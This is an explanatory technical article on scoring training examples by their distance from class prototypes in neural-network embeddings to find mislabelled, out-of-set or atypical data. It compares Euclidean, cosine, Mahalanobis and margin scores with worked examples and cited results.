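# Using distance from class prototypes to find outlying or mislabelled training examples, and when the results can be trusted

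## What is a prototype distance, and what kinds of bad training example is it meant to find?

Prototype distances are scores for finding bad examples in a classifier's labelled training data. A neural network turns each training example into a vector, and the average of the vectors in a class is that class's prototype. An example's score is its distance from the prototype of the class it is labelled as. People then inspect, remove or relabel the most distant examples, or give them less weight in training, usually hoping to make the model more accurate.

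Mislabelled examples are common. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, estimated that on average at least 3.3% of labels are wrong in the test sets of ten widely used benchmarks. Labels gathered from the web are wrong much more often. Lee, He and colleagues (2017), in *CleanNet*, collected 310,000 food photographs from search engines and review sites and estimated that about 80% of the labels were correct. For Clothing1M, a set of a million clothing pictures, the estimate is about 62%. Besides carelessness, Frénay and Kabán (2014), in *A Comprehensive Introduction to Label Noise*, list data too poor to label reliably, classes on which experts disagree, and encoding errors as causes.

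### Embeddings, prototypes and the assumption behind the score

An embedding is the vector a network computes for an example, usually taken just before its final classifying layer. Training pushes the embeddings of different classes apart so that this layer can separate them. As a result, the distance between two images' embeddings reflects differences in their content better than the distance between their raw pixels.

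The prototype of a class, also called its centroid or class mean, is most often the mean embedding of the examples that carry its label:

$$\mu_c = \frac{1}{n_c}\sum_{i:\,y_i=c} z_i$$

Here $z_i$ is the embedding of example $i$, $y_i$ is the label it carries, and $n_c$ is the number of examples labelled $c$. *Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning* (2017) defined prototypes this way for a different task, which was to classify new examples by their distance from each class mean when only a handful of labelled examples are available. Lee and colleagues build a more elaborate prototype by using clustering to pick 50 representative vectors per class and training a small network to blend them into one. For any choice of prototype, the own-class distance is the distance from $z_i$ to the prototype of $y_i$. The label $y_i$ comes from the dataset and may be wrong, so bad examples help to determine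 the prototype used to find them.

The score assumes that the examples of a class cluster around its mean. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Iterative Learning with Open-set Noisy Labels*, state that examples of the same class should have similar high-level representations, and that examples mislabelled into the class should not. There is good evidence for the first part. *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* (2020) found that the spread of embeddings within each class, relative to the spread between classes, keeps shrinking as training goes on. The full effect takes long training past the point of zero training error, but according to *MahaVar* (2026) the trend appears earlier, across many architectures and tasks.

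The evidence for the other half is weaker. A network learns to cluster examples by the labels it receives, including wrong ones. If it has thoroughly learned to label a particular dog as a cat, it may place that dog among the cats, so tight clusters don't prove that the labels are correct. Some classes also form more than one cluster. *Unsupervised Feature Learning in Remote Sensing* (Reite, Kangas and colleagues, 2019) uses satellite images in which the class "Tower" contains visually distinct sub-classes. If the towers form two separate clusters, the prototype is the mean of both and falls in the gap between them. There may be no examples in that gap, in which case every tower is some way from the prototype.

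### Five kinds of suspicious example

An example has a wrong label when it belongs to one class in the dataset but is labelled as another. Wang and colleagues give the example of a dataset with two classes, jasmine and cat, in which someone has labelled a picture of jasmine as a cat. Researchers also call this closed-set noise. It is the easiest case for a prototype score because the true class also has a prototype. The example should lie far from the prototype of its labelled class and near that of its true class, which can then be suggested as the correct label.

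The same search for cats may also return a zoo map or a cartoon character. Such an out-of-set example, called open-set noise in the literature, belongs to none of the dataset's classes, so relabelling can't correct it. It has no prototype of its own, so it may lie far from every prototype, or close to one if it happens to resemble that class. Web collection makes these examples common, but *Combating Noisy Labels through Fostering Self- and Neighbor-Consistency* (2026) still describes them as under-explored compared with ordinary wrong labels.

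Atypical examples are correctly labelled but rare or unusual for their class. Northcutt and colleagues show an image labelled as an airplane that was taken from inside the cockpit, with runway, grass and only part of the nose visible. A model that should recognise airplanes from odd angles needs pictures like this. Gröger, Lionetti and colleagues (2023) look for images included by mistake, and warn in *Intrinsic Self-Supervision for Data Quality Audits* that the same search may also find atypical images, which need different treatment.

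Other examples are ambiguous between classes. For example, a photograph may show two of the listed objects, or a shape might or might not be a potato. These cause the opposite problem, since they may not lie far out. Frénay and Verleysen (2014), in *Classification in the Presence of Label Noise*, point out that where all classes are equally probable, a wrong label is neither a rare event nor an anomaly. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) report measurements that fit this in *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*. They tested a detector that compares gradients (the directions in which each example would change the network) with class averages. On CIFAR-10H, a set of small photographs with labels from many annotators, it caught 39% of the wrong labels on images where at least 90% of annotators chose the true class, and 11–18% on more disputed images. Their detector does not use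 embeddings, but an embedding halfway between two prototypes poses the same difficulty.

Poisoned data are examples that someone has planted to make the trained model misbehave. Unlike accidental labelling errors, they can be chosen to evade the detector, which gives an attacker reason to keep them near the prototype. Evidence about accidental errors therefore doesn't automatically apply to poisoning, and research on the two has been mostly separate. Frénay and Verleysen leave malicious labels out of their survey, and *Data Cleaning and Machine Learning* (Côté, Nikanjam and colleagues, 2023), a review of 101 works on data cleaning, excludes papers on poisoning.

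### Unusual is not the same as wrong

A prototype distance measures how unusual an example is, given a network and a set of labels. It doesn't establish that the example is mislabelled. Frénay and Verleysen stress that outliers can be correctly labelled and that mislabelled examples can look typical. Lee and colleagues make the same criticism of cleaning data by removing outliers, which works only if the outliers are the mislabelled examples. Frénay and Kabán report that some statisticians go further and hold that nobody can detect label noise without making assumptions. That seems right, and a prototype score is only as good as the clustering assumption it relies on.

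Reite and colleagues applied the same logic to xView, a large collection of satellite images, using distance to a neighbour rather than to a prototype. They trained a network without using the labels, measured how far each object lay from its nearest neighbour of the same class, and flagged those whose distance was more than two standard deviations above the class average. The flagged objects included mislabelled ones, but also correctly labelled ones that were partly hidden, crowded together or set against an odd background.

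Northcutt and colleagues used confident learning, which detects label errors from a model's predicted probabilities, to flag 5,440 of the 50,000 images in the ImageNet validation set. They showed each flagged image to five paid workers, along with its given label and the label that the detector proposed. A majority chose the given label for 2,524 images (46%). A majority preferred the proposed label for 1,428 images (26%), which are clear errors that could be fixed by swapping in that label. Another 597 images showed both objects, 293 showed neither, and the workers reached no majority on the remaining 598. A prototype score would produce different proportions, because it uses distances instead of predicted probabilities.

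### The general procedure

Rules for throwing out suspicious data are much older than neural networks. Benjamin Peirce published a criterion for rejecting doubtful astronomical observations in 1852, and later statisticians built many tests on distance from a mean. Researchers studying label noise adopted the idea, computing a measure of anomaly for each example and removing those above a threshold. Deep learning then provided better vectors for computing this measure. In 2017, Lee and colleagues called finding "class prototypes" one of the key ideas for learning from noisy data.

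In *Deep Learning Classification with Noisy Labels*, Sanchez, Guis and colleagues (2020) sorted existing methods for detecting noisy labels into four families. The first looks for examples in sparse regions of the embedding space, the second looks for examples with high training loss or low confidence, and the third trains a separate network to spot bad labels. The fourth treats an example as noisy when its embedding is too dissimilar to the class prototypes. Only two of the eleven methods they compared used prototypes, but the approach is still in use. For instance, *Adaptive Label Error Detection* (2026) fits a Gaussian model to a network's embeddings and treats outliers as probably mislabelled.

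Most versions follow the same steps:

1. Run every training example through a network and keep its embedding.
2. Compute a prototype for each class from the examples that carry its label.
3. Score each example by its own-class distance, or by its prototype margin, which is how much closer it lies to its own prototype than to the nearest other one. The distance may be straight-line, angular or Mahalanobis (which takes the spread of the data into account).
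4. Set a cut-off and flag everything beyond it, or rank the examples and let a person read down from the most suspicious.
5. Remove the flagged examples, relabel them or reduce their weight in training.

In CleanNet, for example, Lee and colleagues compare each image with its class prototype by the cosine of the angle between the two vectors and choose a threshold by cross-validation, usually one for all classes. With "hard" weights, images below the threshold get zero weight, which removes them from training, and all other images get full weight. With "soft" weights, each image's weight is proportional to its cosine, with negative values set to zero. They then retrain the classifier with these weights, and the improved classifier can supply better embeddings for another round. Unlike plain class means, their method needs people to verify some labels first, for at least a fraction of the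 classes.

The five kinds of example need different treatment at step 5. Relabelling fixes a wrong label but doesn't help with a zoo map, which needs a weight of zero. The cockpit photograph should stay as it is. An example's distance from its own class prototype is not enough to distinguish these cases. The prototype margin helps somewhat, because it also shows whether another class's prototype is closer.

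### How to tell whether a score works

To test a score, researchers take a dataset in which they know the bad examples, either because they corrupted the labels themselves or because people checked them. They then measure how well the score finds those examples, often using precision, recall or AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). Precision is the share of flagged examples that are bad, and recall is the share of bad examples that get flagged. Both depend on the cut-off for flagging. AUROC doesn't need a cut-off. It is the chance that a randomly chosen bad example scores higher than a randomly chosen good one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

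A high AUROC can go with poor precision when bad examples are scarce. Suppose a cut-off flags 90% of the bad examples and 5% of the good ones. If 40% of the data are bad, about 92% of the flags are correct. If 3% are bad, only about 36% are correct, because 5% of the good examples outnumber all the bad ones. The AUROC is the same in both cases. Gröger and colleagues saw a similar gap when they added X-ray images to a set of everyday photographs, at a rate of 5%. Their detector, which clusters embeddings by distance, reached an AUROC of 0.984 at finding the X-rays, but its precision averaged over all levels of recall was only 0.55.

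Counting flags is no substitute for checking them. Li and colleagues use a simple identity:

$$\text{share flagged} = \text{true share of bad examples} \times \frac{\text{recall}}{\text{precision}}$$

The number of flagged examples equals the number of mislabelled ones whenever recall equals precision, even if both are low. For example, if 10% of a dataset's labels are wrong and a method flags a random 10% of the examples, the estimated error rate will be about right, but about nine in ten of the flagged examples will be correctly labelled.

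### Four points labelled "cat"

Real embeddings have hundreds of dimensions or more, but two are enough to show how the choice of distance matters. Let the cat prototype be (4, 0) and the dog prototype (0, 4), both computed from many other images and held fixed. Four more images arrive, all labelled "cat":

| Point | Embedding | What the image shows |
|---|---|---|
| A | (3.6, 0.4) | An ordinary cat |
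| B | (0.6, 3.6) | A dog with the wrong label |
| C | (8, 0.5) | A cat, correctly labelled, whose vector is unusually long |
| D | (2.2, −3) | Neither a cat nor a dog |

A good score ranks B and D above A and C. B should be easy to rank correctly because it is very close to the dog prototype. C is harder because it points in nearly the same direction as the cat prototype but is twice as long, so whether it is far from the other cats depends on whether length should count.

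## How do straight-line and angular distances score an example?

Straight-line distance compares the positions of two embeddings, and angular distance compares only the directions in which they point from zero. The straight-line or Euclidean own-class distance of example $i$ is the length of the gap between its embedding and the prototype of its label:

$$d_E(i) = \lVert z_i - \mu_{y_i} \rVert$$

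The usual angular version is the cosine distance:

$$d_{\cos}(i) = 1 - \frac{z_i \cdot \mu_{y_i}}{\lVert z_i \rVert \, \lVert \mu_{y_i} \rVert}$$

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. The cosine distance is therefore 0 if they point the same way, 1 if they are at right angles and 2 if they point in opposite directions. Making an embedding five times longer can change its Euclidean distance to the prototype a lot but leaves its cosine distance unchanged. The two scores differ only because of vector length. If every vector is first rescaled to length one, the squared Euclidean distance is twice the cosine distance, so both scores rank examples identically.

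Some methods give the same ranking as prototype distance without using an explicit prototype. In *Few-shot Learning with Noisy Labels*, Liang, Rangrej and colleagues (2022) look for mislabelled examples by averaging each example's squared Euclidean distance to the others with its label. The average squared distance from a point to a set equals the squared distance to the set's mean plus the set's variance. The variance is the same for every example in a class, so within a class their score ranks examples in the same order as own-class distance.

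Here are the scores for the four images labelled "cat", with the cat prototype at (4, 0) and the dog prototype at (0, 4):

| Point | Euclidean distance to cat | Cosine distance to cat | Euclidean distance to dog | Prototype margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, ordinary cat | 0.57 | 0.006 | 5.09 | 4.5 |
| B, mislabelled dog | 4.95 | 0.836 | 0.72 | −4.2 |
| C, cat with a long vector | 4.03 | 0.002 | 8.73 | 4.7 |
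| D, neither cat nor dog | 3.50 | 0.409 | 7.34 | 3.8 |

Euclidean distance correctly ranks B as the most suspicious example but puts C second. Any cut-off low enough to flag D also flags C, which is a good example of a cat. Cosine distance correctly ranks B and D highest and does not flag C.

### The prototype margin

The last column uses the second prototype as well. The margin is the distance to the nearest other prototype minus the distance to the example's own:

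$$m(i) = \min_{c \neq y_i} \lVert z_i - \mu_c \rVert - \lVert z_i - \mu_{y_i} \rVert$$

A negative margin means that a classifier that picks the nearest prototype would disagree with the label. Only B has a negative margin. C does not, even with straight-line distances, because its long vector puts it further from the dogs as well as from its own class.

D isn't a cat, but it is even less like a dog, so its margin is well above zero and doesn't flag it. If the distances are squared before subtracting, the margin depends only on a point's position along the line from dog to cat, and movement at right angles to that line has no effect. D then scores 41.6 and the ordinary cat A only 25.6, so D looks like the safer cat. An out-of-set example gets a negative margin only if it happens to lie nearer to another class than to the one it is labelled with.

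Own-class distance finds unusual examples of every kind, while the margin finds examples that fit another class better. The margin is the more direct test for wrong labels but is nearly useless for zoo maps and cartoon characters. Computing both seems sensible, because an example with a large own-class distance and a positive margin is a candidate for inspection or removal but not for relabelling.

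A softer margin can count all the other classes instead of only the nearest. *ProcSim*, by Barbany, Lin and colleagues, turns the similarities between an example and every class representative into probabilities, then takes the negative logarithm of the probability of the example's own label. The representatives are vectors that the network learns during training, not class means. Examples that score below a threshold keep their full weight in training, and above it the weight shrinks as the score grows.

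### What the length of a vector carries

Cosine distance does not flag C because it ignores vector length, which is only a good idea if length is not useful for predicting the label. *Feature Density Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection via Normalizing Flows* (2024) describes almost the same case, in which a perfect image of a cat can seem not to belong to the dataset because its vector is unusually long. The paper fixes this by rescaling every vector to length one, which separates the image's content from the classifier's confidence about it.

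An embedding's length can reflect the network's confidence, which is informative. *On the Importance of Embedding Norms in Self-Supervised Learning* (Draganov, Vadgama and colleagues, 2025) studies networks that learn without labels, by giving two altered copies of the same image similar embeddings. These networks train on cosine similarity, which ignores length, but training still affects the lengths because each step pushes an embedding at right angles to itself and so lengthens it. Kinds of image that the network sees often get the most pushes, so their embeddings tend to be longer. In networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the CIFAR-10 test images had slightly shorter embeddings than the training images, and images from a different dataset had much shorter ones.

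They also found that, on versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with labels from several annotators, the consensus label was more often correct for images with longer vectors. On another version with about 50 human judgements per image, annotators agreed more on the images with longer vectors. A short vector is thus some evidence that the label is wrong, but cosine distance misses this evidence because it ignores vector length.

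A fifth image labelled "cat", with embedding (0.5, 0.05), shows the drawback. Its embedding is short, meaning that the network barely responds to it. Yet its cosine distance is 0.005, lower than that of the ordinary cat A, so it counts as an excellent example on an angular score. Its Euclidean distance is 3.5, the same as D's, so Euclidean distance does penalise the short vector. But it penalises long vectors just as readily, and on Draganov and colleagues' evidence, the images with long vectors are the least likely to be mislabelled. Keeping the length as a separate number beside the cosine would make more sense than combining the two into one distance.

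How far to trust vector length depends on the network. *Whitening Inverts the Hierarchy* (2026) reports correlations of −0.66 to −0.09 between an image's vector length and its distance from its nearest neighbours, so typical images tended to have longer vectors, but in some cases the tendency was very weak. As a detector of images from outside the dataset, raw length had AUROCs from 0.16 to 0.77 across four settings. These values fall on both sides of 0.5, so the outside images tended to have shorter vectors in some settings and longer ones in others. In face recognition, *FunFace* (2026) found that among poorer images, the more useful ones tended to have longer vectors, but this relationship reversed among better images.

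*When Does Embedding Magnitude Matter?* (2026) tested a middle option, rescaling only one of the two vectors in each comparison. For classifying images from a handful of examples, this beat both cosine and the Euclidean distance that Prototypical Networks use by default. The gain in classification accuracy may not carry over to finding bad labels. Without evidence about the particular network, cosine looks like the safer default, because one very long vector can't dominate the list of suspect examples.

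### When every embedding points the same way

Angles depend on where zero is, and a network has no particular reason to put zero in the middle of its data. Suppose it added (20, 20) to every embedding in the example, prototypes included. No Euclidean distance would change. The cosine distances would change a great deal:

| Point | Original cosine distance | After adding (20, 20) | After centring |
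|---|---|---|---|
| A, ordinary cat | 0.006 | 0.0002 | 0.00 |
| B, mislabelled dog | 0.836 | 0.0125 | 2.00 |
| C, cat with a long vector | 0.002 | 0.0020 | 0.14 |
| D, neither cat nor dog | 0.409 | 0.0008 | 0.27 |

After the shift, the vectors for the cat prototype and the four images all point roughly towards the upper right, so the angular distances bunch together near zero. Worse, their order changes, and C now looks more suspicious than D.

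The usual fix is centring, which subtracts the mean of all the embeddings from each embedding before computing any angles. With equal numbers of cats and dogs, that mean is (2, 2) before the shift and (22, 22) after it, so the centred scores are the same either way and rank the examples in the right order. C no longer scores almost zero, because the angle is now measured from that mean, and C and the cat prototype lie in somewhat different directions from there.

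This problem is severe in language models. *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (2019) found that the vectors of all words occupy a narrow cone in almost all layers of BERT, ELMo and GPT-2. In GPT-2's last layer, the average cosine similarity between two random words was close to 1. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) found that, in the same layer, the distance from a typical centroid to the common centre was only 0.3 times the distance from that centre to zero.

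Image networks are affected as well. *Ablating Archetypes* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) compares the effect to a distant galaxy, whose stars all appear in nearly the same direction from Earth however far apart they are. Brzozowski and Chung grouped embeddings into clusters and found that the average cosine between cluster centres was 0.362 for a small language model and 0.298 for DINOv2, an image model. Centring brought both to about zero.

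That drop is less impressive than it looks, because centring can produce it by arithmetic alone. *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* (2026) proves that if $K$ vectors have equal lengths after their mean is subtracted, their average pairwise cosine is exactly $-1/(K-1)$ whatever the data, which is close to zero when there are many clusters. The same caution applies to *Beyond coauthorship* (2026), in which the median cosine between embeddings of transport research papers fell from 0.833 to −0.010 after centring and two further corrections. The fall confirms that the corrections removed a shared direction, but a separate test is needed to show whether the corrected distances are any better at picking out bad examples.

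The best evidence on the usefulness of cosine comes from text. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (Parupudi, 2026) compared 19 text encoders on seven datasets of sentence pairs already labelled for similarity or a related judgement. The average cosine between random pairs ranged from 0.016 for all-mpnet-base, an encoder trained for comparing sentences, to 0.996 for GPT-2. In nine of the encoders, a single coordinate held more than 1% of the total variance. Removing the ten highest-variance directions from these nine raised the rank correlation between cosine and the labels from 0.324 to 0.417, while removing ten random directions barely helped. In the other ten encoders, the highest-variance directions carried useful information, and removing them lowered the correlation by 0.014.

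A high average cosine doesn't by itself prove there is a problem. E5-large, one of the encoders that didn't need fixing, had an average of 0.696. A constant offset brings the cosines closer together but can leave most of their order intact, particularly if the offset is large compared with the differences in length. A direction along which the embeddings vary a lot is more harmful, because it outweighs the differences that matter and subtracting the mean doesn't remove it.

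Centring can also weaken results within groups while improving them overall. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026) compared a language model's embeddings of demographic groups with survey data. Centring raised the overall correlation from 0.185 to 0.301, because it put different kinds of group on a common scale. But the correlation fell within each of the three kinds tested, such as combinations of age and party, in one case from 0.455 to 0.375. This matters for prototype scores because they are usually used to rank examples within one class. Anyone deciding whether to centre should therefore check the ranking within classes as well as the pooled AUROC.

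### A separate spread for each class

Neither distance allows for the fact that some classes are more varied than others. An angle of 40 degrees from the prototype might be normal for "furniture" and very odd for "banana". One way to handle this is the von Mises-Fisher distribution, a bell-shaped distribution for directions on the surface of a sphere. For an embedding $\hat z$ rescaled to length one, its density is

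$$p_c(\hat z) = C_D(\kappa_c)\,\exp(\kappa_c\, \hat\mu_c \cdot \hat z)$$

where $\hat\mu_c$ is the direction of the class prototype, and $\kappa_c$ describes how tightly the class clusters around it. At $\kappa_c = 0$ the class is spread evenly over the whole sphere. The factor $C_D(\kappa_c)$, which depends on the number of dimensions $D$, makes the total probability equal one.

PRISM, a method for training image-retrieval networks on noisy labels, uses this distribution. These networks learn embeddings in which pictures of the same thing lie close together. The original version of PRISM, in *Noise-resistant Deep Metric Learning with Ranking-based Instance Selection* (2021), used cosine similarities without a measure of each class's spread. *Noise-Resistant Deep Metric Learning with Probabilistic Instance Filtering* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2021) then added the von Mises-Fisher version.

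Both run while the network is training. At each step PRISM takes a small batch of images and estimates the probability that each label is clean. It compares each image with class means computed from a memory of recent embeddings that passed earlier checks. In the original version the score is

$$P_{\text{clean}}(i) = \frac{\exp(w_{y_i}\cdot \hat z_i)}{\sum_c \exp(w_c \cdot \hat z_i)}$$

where $w_c$ is the mean of the rescaled embeddings of class $c$. PRISM then drops the images with the lowest scores, for instance the bottom 50% if the user thinks that half the labels are wrong, and trains on the rest. Using class means instead of comparing each image with every stored one cut the time for 5,000 training steps on one dataset from 12,295 seconds to 1,777.

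This is another soft margin, and it has the same weakness as the margin. If the two prototypes in the cat and dog example have length one, A scores 0.71, B 0.31, C 0.72 and D 0.80. D, the picture that shows neither animal, therefore gets the highest probability of having a clean label.

The scores are also hard to read as probabilities. A cosine can't exceed 1, so with 100 classes, an image pointing exactly at its own prototype and at right angles to the other 99 would score only $e/(e+99)$, or about 0.03. The von Mises-Fisher version replaces each exponential with the density $p_c$, and the factor $\kappa_c$ enlarges the differences. With $\kappa = 10$ for both classes, B drops to 0.0003 and the other three images rise above 0.999. Liu and colleagues found the same effect on bird photographs with half the labels corrupted. The original scores of clean and mislabelled images overlapped heavily,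 whereas most of the new scores were close to 0 or 1. After 2,500 training steps, nearly all the images that the new version kept had correct labels.

Their largest reported gain in Precision@1, the share of test images whose nearest neighbour belongs to the same class, was 8.37 percentage points. This was on car photographs with 70% of the labels replaced at random, where the von Mises-Fisher version reached 68.93% and the best rival 60.56%. With 10% wrong labels, the same score combined with a different training objective reached 83.62%, about one point above the best rival. Gains were also small on data with naturally occurring noise, at 72.20% against 70.75% on car pictures from the web and 69.92% against 69.64% on food.

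Estimating a spread also takes data. On a set of online product photos with about five images per class, the von Mises-Fisher version usually did worse than the original. With 20% wrong labels and one of the two training objectives, it reached 73.22%, compared with 78.01% for the original and 76.50% for no filtering. Liu and colleagues blame poor estimates of $\kappa$. In their simulation with five samples, however, the mean squared error was about 156, or a typical error of 12 on a true value of 537. That seems too small to be the whole explanation, and a mean direction based on five images is also unreliable. The method also added about 39% to training time on the car and bird datasets.

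Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025) made a more serious criticism in *Enhancing Sample Utilization in Noise-robust Deep Metric Learning*. They found that PRISM discards too many images and then overfits those it keeps. On the car photographs, PRISM did very well on the training images it selected, but its precision on the test set fell substantially later in training. They attribute this to confirmation bias, in which the network grows more confident about the images it has already accepted and never learns from the rest.

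Their own method keeps the original PRISM score but changes what happens to rejected images. It groups them with similar-looking images and trains on those groups. With half the car labels wrong, this raised Precision@1 from 72.93% to 76.33%. The score was fairly reliable, since more than 90% of the car images it accepted were correctly labelled. The correctly labelled images it rejected were often the difficult ones of their class, which are valuable for training.

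Yu and colleagues tested the 2021 original, so their results don't show whether the von Mises-Fisher version overfits in the same way. Even if it does, the two sets of findings are compatible, because Liu and colleagues used a separate validation set to choose which trained model to report and stopped some runs early, which would hide a later decline.

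## What does the Mahalanobis distance add, and what does it assume?

The Mahalanobis distance measures how far an embedding lies from its prototype relative to how much the data normally vary in that direction. A gap of three units means little along a direction in which cats differ a lot, and is very suspicious along one in which they are nearly all alike. The statistician P. C. Mahalanobis introduced the measure in 1936 to compare measurements of skulls. For a training example $i$ with label $y_i$ it is

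$$d_M(i) = \sqrt{(z_i - \mu_{y_i})^\top\, \Sigma^{-1}\, (z_i - \mu_{y_i})}$$

The covariance matrix $\Sigma$ records how much each coordinate of the embedding varies and how each pair of coordinates varies together. Another way of writing the formula shows what the inverse does. Any covariance matrix has a set of directions, at right angles to each other, along which the data are uncorrelated. If $\lambda_k$ is the variance along direction $k$, and $a_k$ is the example's displacement from the prototype along it, then

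$$d_M(i)^2 = \sum_k \frac{a_k^2}{\lambda_k}$$

Each term is a squared number of standard deviations. If the variance is the same in every direction, the Mahalanobis distance is the Euclidean distance divided by a constant. Many papers call the squared version the Mahalanobis distance. Omitting the square root doesn't change the ranking.

In the cat and dog example, suppose cats have a variance of 4 in the first coordinate and 0.25 in the second, and the coordinates are uncorrelated. The standard deviations are then 2 and 0.5.

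| Point | Euclidean distance to cat | Mahalanobis, cats' own covariance | Mahalanobis, covariance shared with dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, ordinary cat | 0.57 | 0.82 | 0.39 |
| B, mislabelled dog | 4.95 | 7.40 | 3.40 |
| C, cat with a long vector | 4.03 | 2.24 | 2.77 |
| D, neither cat nor dog | 3.50 | 6.07 | 2.40 |

With the cats' own covariance, the ranking is right. C is four units from the prototype in the first coordinate, but that is only two standard deviations. D is three units away in the second coordinate, which is six standard deviations. Cosine distance also ranked B and D highest, but it ignores length altogether, whereas Mahalanobis distance accounts for how much the length of cat embeddings varies. It still doesn't solve every problem with length, since the very short embedding at (0.5, 0.05) scores only 1.75 and so looks less suspicious than C.

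### One covariance for all classes

The last column of the table uses the version that most deep-learning work has adopted. It comes from Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, a different team from the one behind CleanNet. They wanted a trained classifier to reject test images unlike its training data, such as a house number shown to a network that knows only animals and vehicles. They compute a mean for each class and one covariance matrix for all classes together:

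$$\hat\Sigma = \frac{1}{N}\sum_c \sum_{i:\,y_i=c} (z_i-\mu_c)(z_i-\mu_c)^\top$$

Here $N$ is the total number of training examples. The formula subtracts from each example the mean of its class, so the matrix describes the average spread within classes, not the gaps between them. A test image's score is its smallest squared distance to any class mean.

The method assumes that each class follows a Gaussian distribution, the bell curve extended to many dimensions, and that all classes have the same spread. Lee and colleagues point out that if both assumptions hold, the probability of each class given an embedding has exactly the form of softmax, the function that most networks use to turn their final scores into probabilities. They conclude that the embeddings of a softmax classifier might be distributed this way. But other distributions also lead to softmax probabilities, so the embeddings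 need not be Gaussian.

In their experiments, assigning each test image to the nearest class mean by Mahalanobis distance was about as accurate as using the network's own classifier. This is good evidence that the means and the shared covariance capture what separates the classes, but weaker evidence about the edges of each class, which matter more for finding outliers.

Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020), in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, call the equal-spread assumption unreasonable. Networks classify largely by direction, so each class tends to stretch outwards from zero in its own direction. If the dogs in the example stretch along the second coordinate as the cats do along the first, their variances are 0.25 along the first coordinate and 4 along the second. Averaging the two classes' variances gives 2.125 along both coordinates, and the Mahalanobis distance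 becomes the Euclidean distance divided by 1.46. It therefore ranks points exactly as Euclidean distance does, and C is again more suspicious than D.

In practice, the shared version still did better than Euclidean distance. Kamoi and Kobayashi report AUROCs of 0.939 for Mahalanobis distance and 0.893 for Euclidean distance, using a network trained on CIFAR-10 and house numbers as the outside images. In Lee and colleagues' test of the same pair of datasets, the classifier's own confidence reached 0.899. Their full method reached 0.991, but it also adds a small, calculated change to each test image and combines scores from several layers of the network. They tuned these extras on known outside images or on adversarial images (images deliberately altered to fool a network). Someone who computes only the last-layer distance should expect an AUROC closer to 0.939 than to 0.991.

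### From test images to training examples

The formula can also be used on training data, but the scoring rule has to change. Lee and colleagues use the smallest distance to any class, so a dog image with the wrong label scores as normal because it is close to the dog prototype. Finding it requires the own-class distance or the prototype margin.

Unlike a test image, a training example is used to estimate the means and the covariance, and if its label is wrong, the network may already have learned that label. The standard formulas above are not robust to bad data, although statisticians have developed estimates that are.

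Lee and colleagues tested their method with bad training labels by assigning random labels to varying shares of the CIFAR-10 training images. The detector still rejected test images from outside CIFAR-10 well, while two rival methods got worse. This suggests that the estimates can remain useful despite a good deal of label noise. They did not measure whether the training images with random labels had high scores, which someone cleaning a dataset needs to know.

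*Adaptive Label Error Detection* is closer to that task. It denoises embeddings from an intermediate layer, reduces their dimensionality, fits a separate Gaussian to each class, and applies a likelihood-ratio test. The ratio compares how well two Gaussians fit the same example, so it is similar to a prototype margin that accounts for each class's spread. On several medical imaging datasets, the method found markedly more of the wrong labels than established methods did, without losing precision.

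However, most research on the Mahalanobis distance is still about unfamiliar test images. Its results apply most directly to out-of-set training examples, such as the zoo map among the cats, and only indirectly to wrong labels.

### Small shifts get lost among many dimensions

Squared Mahalanobis distance sums one term per dimension, so harmless variation adds up. Suppose embeddings have 768 dimensions, a common size, and a class is exactly Gaussian with known mean and covariance. Each term then has a mean of 1 and a variance of 2, so the squared distance of a correctly labelled example averages 768, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2 \times 768} \approx 39$.

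A bad example might be shifted by five standard deviations in one direction and be ordinary in all the others. Checking only that direction would catch it almost every time. But the shift adds only $5^2 = 25$ to the squared distance, which is about two-thirds of that squared distance's standard deviation among good examples. The AUROC therefore falls from above 0.999 for the single direction to about 0.67 for the full distance.

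For wrong labels, the margin avoids much of this problem. Suppose the cat and dog means are five standard deviations apart and both classes have the same covariance. If we subtract an image's squared distance to "cat" from its squared distance to "dog", the variation in all directions unrelated to the difference between the classes cancels. True cats then average +25 and mislabelled dogs −25, each with a standard deviation of 10, so the two groups hardly overlap. This works in any number of dimensions if the means and covariance are estimated well, but it doesn't help with out-of-set examples.

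### When a class has too few examples

A covariance matrix for 768 dimensions contains 295,296 separate numbers. A class with a few hundred examples can't determine them, and its covariance matrix has no ordinary inverse because the examples don't vary in every direction. The usual workaround is a pseudo-inverse, which inverts the matrix only along the directions in which the data vary. According to *Igeood* (2022), this is often necessary for deep embeddings.

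If a class has no more examples than dimensions and uses its own covariance, the pseudo-inverse makes the score useless. Put the $n$ embeddings of the class, minus their mean, into the rows of a matrix $X$. With the usual sample covariance $X^\top X/(n-1)$, the squared distance of example $i$ is

$$d_M(i)^2 = (n-1)\,H_{ii}, \qquad H = X(X^\top X)^{+}X^\top$$

where $^{+}$ marks the pseudo-inverse. The matrix $H$ projects onto the space spanned by the columns of $X$. Barring exact coincidences in the data, those columns span every list of $n$ numbers that sums to zero. This makes $H$ the same whatever the embeddings are, with $1 - 1/n$ in every diagonal position. Every example therefore has the same squared distance:

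$$d_M(i)^2 = \frac{(n-1)^2}{n}$$

In a class of 500 images with 768-dimensional embeddings, every image has a squared Mahalanobis distance of 498.0, whether it shows an ordinary cat, a mislabelled dog or a zoo map, so the AUROC is exactly 0.5. The problem fades only gradually as the class grows. With 1,000 images, the squared distances average 767, but none can exceed 998, however unusual the image, because each image also inflates the covariance used to calculate its distance.

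Pooling the classes to estimate one shared covariance is one remedy. A dataset with 100 classes of 500 images then has 50,000 images for the estimate, which is plenty for 768 dimensions. However, pooling assumes that every class has the same spread.

Another remedy is shrinkage, which mixes the estimated covariance with a simpler one that has the same variance in every direction:

$$\Sigma_\alpha = (1-\alpha)\,\hat\Sigma + \alpha\,\bar\lambda\, I$$

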